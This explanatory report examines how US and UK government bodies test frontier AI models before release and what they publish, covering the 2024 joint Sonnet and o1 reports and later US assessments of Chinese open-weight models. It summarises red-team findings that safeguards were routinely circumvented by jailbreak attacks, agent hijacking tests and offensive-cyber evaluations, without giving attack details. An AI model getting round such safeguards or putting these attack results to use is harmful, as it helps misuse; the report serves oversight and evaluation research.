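# Nondisclosure and selective publication of government pre-deployment test results for AI models

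## What is a government pre-deployment test, and who sees the result?

A government pre-deployment test is an evaluation of an artificial intelligence model that a public body carries out before the company that trained the model (the developer) releases it. In the United States, a small unit of the Commerce Department (the US center) leads the unclassified testing. In the United Kingdom, an institute inside the government's science department (the UK institute) does this work. Both depend on developers' cooperation, and neither publishes everything it finds. By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The announcement didn't name any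 of the models.

The tests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute said it chose systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general abilities, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this rule could miss other systems that pose a risk.

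### What the testers look for

Much of the work concerns misuse, and tests how far a model would help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. The US web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the center's focus as "demonstrable risks" in these areas and lists a separate task of looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversary countries' models. The British program is broader. Researchers at the AI Security Institute also study autonomy, meaning whether a system can do AI research on its own, copy itself, manipulate people or evade attempts to control it. They also attack safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, to test how well they hold.

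The methods differ in how much time and effort they take. The quickest is a set of questions with automatic grading. In an agent test, the testers connect the model to software tools and give it a longer task, such as finding a "flag" they have hidden in a target computer system. Outside experts may also try to get dangerous help from the model, which is called red-teaming. The slowest method is the uplift study, in which researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute described a plan to use these methods in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, testers spend one to two weeks on manual work, and several more weeks on the most serious cases. The testers named tight timelines before a release as a key difficulty.

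A result is usually more than a single number. It may include scores, comparisons with human experts or older models, a record of the attacks that got past the safeguards, and a judgment about how much the findings matter. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's public list of posts, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. That summary reveals little, but the step-by-step record behind it might be useful to an attacker.

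Developers frequently give the US center versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. If a model refuses to answer, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who found a way around the refusal. But a capability score may then describe a system that no customer will ever use, so readers need to know which version the testers had.

Much of this testing could be done after a model is on sale, and some of it is. Early access matters because the developer can still act on what the testers find, for example by strengthening a safeguard against a specific attack. It also gives officials time to prepare. A senior US official told Politico in September 2026 that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared new models with partners (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Government testers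 can also use national security information that companies lack, which CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* gives as a main reason for having state institutes. Using this information makes some of their results harder to publish.

### The two bodies and their powers

The UK institute grew out of a government team called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers launched it as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament, states that its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. It now reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

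The American unit has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and was to serve as industry's main point of contact in the government. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By November the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

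The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

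Neither body can block a release. The UK institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any system as "safe"; its testers have said the science is too young for that. Lutnick stated the American position in May 2025: "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles, share the data with the public and set national standards. AI developers volunteer their models for testing, and the tests do not lead to standards.

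This weakness applies to the testing bodies, not to their governments as a whole. Stan reported, citing Bloomberg, that earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Other government officials may therefore act on a risk that a testing body can only describe.

### The path of a result

Testing is voluntary in both the US and the UK, so the developer first decides whether to give the testers a model. If it doesn't, there is no result to publish or withhold. Other parties can influence the developer's decision. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them, and Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

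After a test, the developer receives the findings. NIST describes the purpose as "voluntary product improvements", and the UK institute gives no warranty that its feedback is accurate. The developer then decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as it stands.

Other agencies are next to see the result, and in the United States they may already have taken part in the test. Specialists from across the government join the center's evaluations and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the center's agreements with developers also allow for testing in classified settings. A second channel was added in June 2026 by Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security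 Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

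The center has a modest role in this channel. The lead agencies must consult several offices on the design, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but the order does not name Commerce among the offices for the NSA director to consult on a particular model. The center's independence is also in question. Two former officials told the Associated Press in the autumn of 2026 that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

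In Britain, the institute itself passes findings to policymakers at home and in allied governments. Its 2023 founding paper said it would share outcomes with other countries where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The paper's list of recipients includes policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public, but does not list Parliament separately.

The American order also does not require reports to Congress. Members who want results have had to request them by letter, and they have written to different officials. On 30 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials, the National Cyber Director and the head of the science and technology office (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter asked for publication only "to the extent possible" (Budd,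 2026). In August a group of Democratic senators also wrote to the White House to ask how it assesses frontier models (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna instead sent his questions about missing findings on Chinese models to the Commerce Secretary (Khanna, 2026). Legislators could not assume that the agency running the tests also controlled the results.

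In June 2026, administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. An assessment of at least one Chinese model has appeared since, though. In August, the White House finalized its testing framework, which sets the rules for the new channel, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the White House cyber office declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a qualified right to government records.

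In a written policy, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) said it would publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It did not say how it would choose among the results that the restrictions allow it to publish.

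### Five degrees of disclosure

"Published" and "secret" are too crude for what happens at the end of this path. Five degrees cover the cases, from least to most open:

1. No acknowledgement. Neither the agency nor the developer tells the public that a test took place. From outside, this looks exactly like no test at all.
2. Acknowledgement without a result. Somebody confirms the test and stops there. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair confirmed that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, gave no name and no finding, and promised to share more in due course.
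3. Developer summary. The company describes the government's findings in its own words, usually in a system card, the report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests that developers tend to publish at release.
4. Agency summary. The testing body publishes its main findings in brief and under its own name, as the UK institute did in 2026 with blog posts on GPT-5.5 and on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.
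5. Technical report. The testing body sets out its methods, scores and limitations in enough detail for other researchers to examine the reasoning. The joint US–UK reports of late 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, are the standard examples.

A degree of disclosure applies to one test of one identifiable model, and it can vary by subject. The two British posts from 2026 deal with cyberattacks, so readers can't learn from them whether the same models would help with a biological weapon. In May 2024 the UK institute published headline results for several models already on the market but declined to name them, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. This was an agency summary in form, but it was close to no acknowledgement for anyone deciding whether to trust a particular product.

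The scale measures how much information the public receives and from whom. It does not show whether the agencies withhold only the details that could do harm or the conclusions as well. It also does not show how citizens and legislators interpret the absence of a published result, or whether they should take it as good news, bad news or no news.

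## What did the joint US–UK reports of late 2024 disclose?

In late 2024 the US center and the UK institute, then called US AISI and UK AISI, published detailed results from two pre-deployment tests. On 19 November they released a 47-page technical report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 18 December they released a 34-page report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The US and UK bodies worked together on methods and interpretation, but each ran its own tests on each model and wrote up its own findings. MLex's trade-press summary, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), put "joint" in quotation marks and described the tests as parallel. The US center gained access after formal agreements with both companies, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* presented as the first of their kind. A third exercise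 that autumn, conducted with Singapore using Llama 3.1, is a separate case because NIST explained that its purpose was to practice joint testing, not to produce new results.

The reports' scores describe models that are no longer among the leaders. According to *o1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, o1 ranked first of 86 models at its release. By mid-2026 it ranked 124th of 248, and the upgraded Sonnet ranked 157th. The reports still matter because they show how much two governments could publish about a named commercial model.

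### Access and method

The testers had what they called a "limited period of access" to each model before its release. They didn't disclose the dates, the number of days or the number of staff, so readers can't tell whether the results reflect three days of work or three weeks.

The reports did describe how the testers used the time. The testers first ran trial versions of the tests on a separate set of practice tasks, read the logs, and fixed prompts and software that were limiting the model's performance. Then they ran the full set. With o1, problems remained after the full run, so they returned to the practice tasks and later ran everything again.

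Neither team could promise that it had tested the model customers would use. For Sonnet, the testers warned only that an updated version might give different results. For o1, they had an early version that made errors when it called software tools or formatted its output, and that lacked some of the safety mitigations planned for the public release. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They wrote that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many tests, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

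Each score appears beside scores for models already on the market. The testers compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June 2024 predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, although they did not run all of these models on every test. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison. These comparisons help in judging risk, because a new model adds little danger if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. The testers cautioned against using the figures to rank products. They had tuned their software mainly to the two Sonnet models in the first report, and they mostly did not adjust for differences in cost between models.

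Where an attacker could easily check whether an attempt had worked, the testers counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. They reported uncertainty as one standard error, calculated from the number of tasks and the spread of scores across them. The standard error indicates how much an average might change with a different sample of tasks, but not how it might change if somebody built better software around the model.

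The table below gives the main capability scores. "Best older model" means the highest score among the comparison models the testers ran on that test. A figure has no ± if the reports print no numerical margin beside it.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges, solved within ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0 ± 8.0% | 35.0 ± 7.6% |
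| US: the same challenges, average success per attempt | 26.5 ± 6.6% | 25.8 ± 6.5% | 34.5 ± 7.1% | 29.8 ± 6.9% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level, within ten attempts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, within ten attempts | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning programs | 57.3 ± 7.3% | 46.2 ± 5.3% | 47.7 ± 4.0% | 48.7 ± 6.9% |
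| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Hacking tasks

The clearest difference between a new model and its rivals was on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. Given ten attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 18 and the best older models solved 14. That gap is not conclusive, because the standard errors are about eight percentage points. But the US center also compared the models challenge by challenge and found that o1 had solved every one that any of the others had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. The upgraded Sonnet had solved 13 in November, one fewer than the best older model, and the center treated this as no difference.

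The center published each model's success rate on every challenge, next to the time the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. No model in either report solved a challenge that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes, and the longest had taken almost 25 hours. Since Cybench is public, outside researchers could run the same challenges and compare their results on each one.

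The UK institute disclosed less about its tasks. Of its 47 challenges, 15 came from a public competition, and experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32 privately. The reports briefly describe several examples but do not include the full set. The institute's reasons were that private tasks can represent particular misuse scenarios and that their solutions are less likely to be in a model's training data.

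The institute's reviewers graded each task by the skill a person would need. At the "apprentice" level, which means one to three years of professional experience, the upgraded Sonnet completed five of 14 tasks (36%) and its predecessor completed four (29%). The institute also had a person give Sonnet hints or correct its course on three tasks it had failed by itself, but Sonnet still failed to complete them.

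Most of the UK tasks in these tests were at the two easiest levels, a few were at practitioner or expert level, and none represented the skill of a state-backed attacker. The institute ran no automated tests of social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access, or of knowledge about critical infrastructure. It stated that it had not had time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

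Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, along with the US center's own experts, read transcripts of the o1 tests. They assessed how realistic the challenges were and what the model's strengths and weaknesses might mean for real operations. The report mentions this review but does not include their opinions. For readers interested in national security, this may be the most important omission from the hacking results, because those opinions interpreted the published scores.

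### Software and AI development

The US center used MLAgentBench, a public set of tasks in which an agent must improve a machine-learning program. If the starting program scores *b*, the best human entry scores *h* and the agent's version scores *s*, the agent earns (*s* − *b*)/(*h* − *b*), limited to the range 0% to 100%. Sonnet averaged 57% in November. Its predecessor averaged 46%, and the center did not find the difference statistically significant.

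In December the center ran a similar test with more attempts, different time limits and a slightly different set of tasks. The older Sonnet, the same June 2024 model in both reports, averaged 30%, down 16 points. That drop is larger than most of the gaps between rival models in the table. A percentage alone in a press release would have told readers very little, because the scores depend so much on details found only in the technical reports.

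The November comparison also left out o1-preview. When the center added that model in December, it and the upgraded Sonnet both averaged 49%. Sonnet's apparent lead in the first report therefore depended partly on which other models the center had tested.

The UK institute used its own collection of tasks, more than half of which it had adapted from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sonnet did slightly better than its predecessor in software engineering, while o1 did worse than Sonnet. The faults in the early version of o1 may have contributed to its weaker performance. In one group of tasks, where the model must cope with software tools that may be broken, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview.

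The institute disclosed that, in its tests of Sonnet, it had not attempted some tasks the intended number of times and may have counted some technical breakdowns as failures by the model.

Readers can also find errors that the testers missed. In the o1 report, the summary of the UK hacking tests gives o1's score on apprentice-level tasks as 46%, equal to the best older model. The results section gives 36%, ten points behind it. The shorter web version, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also uses 36%, so someone who had only the summary of the o1 report would have got the wrong result. Smaller errors include two different release dates for Sonnet and a table that lists eight machine-learning tasks where the text refers to nine.

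### Biology

The US center published biology results for both models, but the UK institute published none. Both reports include the sentence: "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time." MLex noticed the omission in the Sonnet report on the day that report was published.

The wording shows that the institute had biology findings, but the institute did not describe its tests, give a reason for withholding the results or indicate when it might release them. Of the five degrees of disclosure, the British biology work falls under acknowledgement without a result, although the two reports otherwise reached the most open degree.

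The American results came from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The center used five of LAB-Bench's eight question sets, 1,166 questions in all, and compared the models with PhD-level experts. Sonnet did slightly better than the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools, and about as well at reading tables. It was weaker on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and planning cloning experiments.

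The o1 model matched the experts on tables and, with tools, approached them on sequences. It also matched them on cloning when the center asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. The center rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one, and scores generally fell. Some of o1's answers were off by only one, such as 380 where the correct length was 379.

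None of these questions tested whether a model could help make a weapon. The US center said in the Sonnet report that it had examined ordinary research tasks, not knowledge of biological weapons or help with clearly dangerous work. That choice probably made the results easier to publish, but it also made them less informative about the danger that prompted the testing. In December, the center wrote that it was still uncertain how o1's abilities might translate into real-world risks.

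### Safeguards

The most unflattering findings concern Sonnet's safeguards. The UK institute tried an attack it had already developed against the older Sonnet, using harmful requests from a public collection called HarmBench. The upgraded model complied with 77.8% of the requests on the first attempt and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. In a separate test of the model as an agent, a different attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

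The US center ran its own tests and graded the answers from 1 to 5 for how much help they gave. Without an attack, 98% of answers received the lowest grade. Under each of four attacks, at least half of the answers received a 4 or a 5. The upgrade brought some improvement. With 20 attempts per request, one attack worked at least once on 53% of requests to the older Sonnet but on only 19% of requests to the new one.

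US AISI and UK AISI published a web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, in which the UK institute concluded that the safeguards it tested "can be routinely circumvented". Both bodies added that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. The two governments thus publicly disclosed a weakness in the safeguards of a named product that was then on sale.

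The reports identify the attacks only by number or by a general label, so they don't give attackers instructions. The UK institute also kept private its list of 115 requests for help with crime. In contrast, the US center published the complete instructions for the AI model that graded the answers, along with a comparison of the model's grades and its own staff's grades on 50 examples. The grades matched exactly on 32 examples and were within one point on 47. Readers could therefore judge how far to trust the measurement without learning how to repeat the attacks.

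UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that the 2024 results are a poor guide to today's models, though they still have some relevance. It found that the strongest safeguards now take much longer to defeat for some kinds of request, but the institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

The o1 report covers hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but contains no test of whether the model's safeguards hold. The testers did not give a reason. The early version they tested was missing some mitigations, which may explain the omission, because testing incomplete defenses would have revealed little about the finished product. People who used o1 therefore got no government findings on a subject that had produced the most striking results a month earlier.

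### No verdict, and no results before release

Both reports describe their findings as preliminary and caution against treating them as a sign that a system is "safe or appropriate for release". The testers had covered only a few subjects, with methods that were still changing, and had spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a person to do it. A user with more time and money might get better performance from the model. Estimating the risk would also require information that the tests did not cover.

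The reports set no score that would have counted as too dangerous, and they don't record what Anthropic or OpenAI did with the findings. For example, the Sonnet report shows that the model's safeguards failed, but not whether Anthropic strengthened them before the release, decided that other protections were sufficient, or changed nothing.

Both companies had the initial findings before they released their models, but the public reports followed 28 days after Sonnet's release on 22 October and 13 days after o1's on 5 December. In the o1 system card, published on release day, OpenAI (2024) confirmed only that the two institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" and that the card did not include their evaluations.

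That left outsiders unsure what the institutes had tested. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that some of OpenAI's own published tests did not reflect the released model. He hoped the institutes had tested the released version, but he couldn't tell. On 18 December, the institutes disclosed that they had tested an early version.

Publication at that stage could still be useful. Customers could consider the results, researchers could check the methods, and legislators could ask questions. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, for example, used the Sonnet findings to argue that the US center's work was important. But nobody could use either report to argue publicly for delaying a release, because each model was already on sale when its report came out.

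## What has the US center published since 2025, and why did it stop?

Between January 2025 and early December 2026, the US center published test results for eight AI models in six reports. Chinese companies made all eight models, and all were already available to the public when the results came out. The center's last known report devoted to an American model, OpenAI's o1, is from December 2024.

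Administration officials reportedly told the center to pause its public reports in June 2026, but by then it had gone almost 18 months without publishing a report on an American model, so the instruction can't have ended those reports. It didn't immediately end the reports on Chinese models either, since three of the six came out after it.

### The six reports

All the models in the table are open-weight, or were about to become so when the center reported on them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, and the developer can't take the copies back.

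| Published | Model and Chinese developer | Timing | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | After release | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 36 days after release | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American models |
| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | After release | Most capable Chinese model the center had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier |
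| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 31 days after release | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 7 days after release, 4 days before the deadline for publishing its weights | Well below the best American models at hacking, with safeguards that did not prevent it from trying |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 34 days after release | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

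The September 2025 DeepSeek report covered much more than dangerous abilities. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center also compared the models' cost and popularity with those of American rivals. It warned that security shortcomings and censorship could pose risks to software developers, consumers and national security, and said DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summarized the results more simply, saying they showed that "American AI dominates".

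NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* includes scores on eight tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that the center had also used in 2024, the model solved 40.0% of tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5% and Anthropic's Opus 4 solved 46.9%. On a mathematics test called SMT 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score in the table, 93.1%, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. In its summary, the center stressed that the model lagged behind leading American ones and didn't mention that it came first in mathematics, though readers could see this in the published scores.

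The center also tested whether Kimi K2 Thinking repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the testers asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Few people were using the model. In its first month, it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month.

By 2026 the center was also describing a model's capability in terms of how many months it trailed other models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026) and put it about eight months behind the leading American models on an aggregate measure (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

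The center's two July 2026 reports show how such a measure works. The center combines results from many tests into one score for each model. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400), so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about ten times in eleven. The center then looks for an American model with a similar score and notes when it came out.

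By this method, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was roughly equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. In hacking, it was roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a full technical report of 21 pages, found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting prompts designed to defeat its safeguards and hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent. The center added that such resistance offers limited protection, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway.

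The US center tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK institute, and only for hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main exercises. In ExploitBench, a public test, a model receives 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

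The other exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, but Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. They also listed ways the simulation was easier than a real attack, such as having no one defending the network.

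This is the closest the center has come since 2024 to publishing a result before a release. Moonshot had already deployed Kimi K3 but had not yet published the weights, which it planned to do by 27 July. Anyone who wanted to argue for keeping the weights private had four days to cite a government test.

The report on GLM-5.3 followed in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited the center's finding about the model's hacking ability and added their own tests. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper was published through Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison isn't neutral.

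### Where the American results appear

The center does publish some results for American models. It has to test them to measure how far a Chinese model lags, and its reports include their scores for comparison. The Kimi K2 Thinking table, for example, has full columns of results for GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Some of these comparisons rely on access that ordinary customers don't have. In the Kimi K3 tests, the two governments' testers ran closed American models, whose weights the developers keep private, with system-level safeguards disabled. So the center has published some findings that probably depended on developers' help, although the report's text gives the American results mainly as group averages.

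The center appears to have published no report since 2025 whose subject is an American model, and no result that it obtained before an American model's release. NIST's news list in early December 2026 included no such item after the joint reports of 2024. The list omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report, so it could also be missing a report on an American model. That seems unlikely, because reporters and senators spent much of 2026 asking where these results were, and somebody would probably have pointed to one.

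As it appeared, then, the center publishes findings on Chinese models but not pre-release findings on American ones. But these two groups of findings differ in both the developer's country and the time of the test. There is no sign that a Chinese company has ever given the center a model before release, so nobody knows what the center would do with that kind of result. Its handling of American models after their release is better evidence of whether the developer's country matters. The center evidently has results for several of these models, enough to fill columns in a table, but it has not given any of them a report of its own, which timing alone can't explain.

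### What the count of more than 40 includes

NIST put the center's total at more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but this may include tests of models that were already on sale. NIST gave the total for "such evaluations" after explaining that agreements with developers allow the center to test models before release and to carry out "post-deployment assessment and other research". It didn't give a separate number for pre-release tests.

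It also didn't explain whether the total includes Chinese models, which the center can test without any agreement, or the tests from 2024, when the center had a different name. Two rounds of tests on the same model might count as one evaluation or two.

Still, it is possible to set an upper limit on the share of evaluations published. By the date of the announcement, the center had published reports on two American models in 2024 and five Chinese models since. If the total includes all seven and counts each as one evaluation, then more than 30 evaluations had no report of their own, and the published share was at most about one in six. If the total covers only work done under agreements with developers, only the two American models count, and the share was at most one in twenty.

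Both figures show that the published reports are a small and unrepresentative sample of the center's work, so a reader can't use them to estimate what the rest contain. Neither figure shows that the center hid something alarming more than 30 times. Some evaluations may have been brief checks or may have found little, and some results probably reached the public as comparison scores.

### Why only Chinese models have reports of their own

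Consent is the simplest explanation. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, test it and publish the scores without Z.ai's permission. But a company that lends the center an unreleased model can set conditions and decline to lend the next one.

This explains the missing pre-release results well. It doesn't explain the treatment of gpt-oss, which is as open as the Chinese models and which the center has already tested. The center published scores for GPT-5, which isn't open but is available to any paying customer. The 2024 reports also show that American companies can accept publication, even of findings as unflattering as those on Sonnet's safeguards.

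Another explanation is the center's mission, which, as NIST describes it, includes evaluating adversary countries' AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. That is why the center counts downloads and measures agreement with party talking points. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for the center, including tracking strategic competition between the United States and China and shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI.

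A center with those priorities would naturally write about DeepSeek, but its mission also includes evaluating the capabilities of American systems. The mission therefore explains the reports on Chinese models better than it explains the lack of reports on American ones.

Another explanation is that it suits the government politically to publish critical findings about foreign rivals but not about American companies. Lutnick's comment on the DeepSeek report fits this explanation. So does a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) praising the center for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

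The content of the reports provides little evidence for or against this motive. Several findings are uncomfortable for the US government: GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in hacking, and Kimi K3 completed an attack that only a few models had completed before. But almost any finding about a Chinese model can serve the government, which makes the motive hard to test against the results. If the model is weak, officials can say American companies are winning, and if it is strong and poorly protected, they can say customers should avoid it.

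Resources may also matter. Transformer reported that the center had less than a third of the UK institute's staff and about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The team's small size could explain why there are only six full reports. Having to choose a few subjects, together with the center's instructions, could also explain why all six concern China.

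Consent and the center's instructions are the best-supported of these explanations, because both rest on public documents. They don't explain why the center has published no report on a released American model. Political convenience would explain that, and so would a small office following its stated priorities, but no document or named official has confirmed either. A full report on gpt-oss, or on any American model already on sale, would count against the political explanation. The center could write one without anyone's permission.

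### April and May 2026

The White House abruptly removed Collin Burns as the center's director in April, just before its busiest period. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, Burns's former employer, but did not name any official who gave that reason. Chris Fall succeeded Burns.

On 5 May the center announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cited a spokesperson as saying that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form. The center therefore had agreements with five leading American developers. The announcement came one day after press reports that the administration was considering closer oversight, possibly including government clearance of new models before release. Fall said the agreements would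 help the center expand its work "in the public interest at a critical moment".

Later that month the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation. Copies of the text survive, so its content isn't in doubt. The announcement is also missing from NIST's current news list, but this is only weak evidence of deletion because the list has gaps.

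There is no evidence that the agreements ended when the page disappeared. Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer in July that it was testing frontier models as before. The deleted page was where the center had named its three new partners and given its total of more than 40 evaluations, so anyone checking either fact now has to rely on a copy or on press coverage.

### The order and the instruction of June 2026

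President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after postponing it. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before its wider release. The final version reduced this to 30 days.

The part of the order that matters most for publication is a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' hacking abilities. A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. If the process is classified, the tasks may be secret as well as the scores, and outsiders might not learn how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The order also let the NSA director decide when it was appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers, as the letter from Senator Budd's office pointed out.

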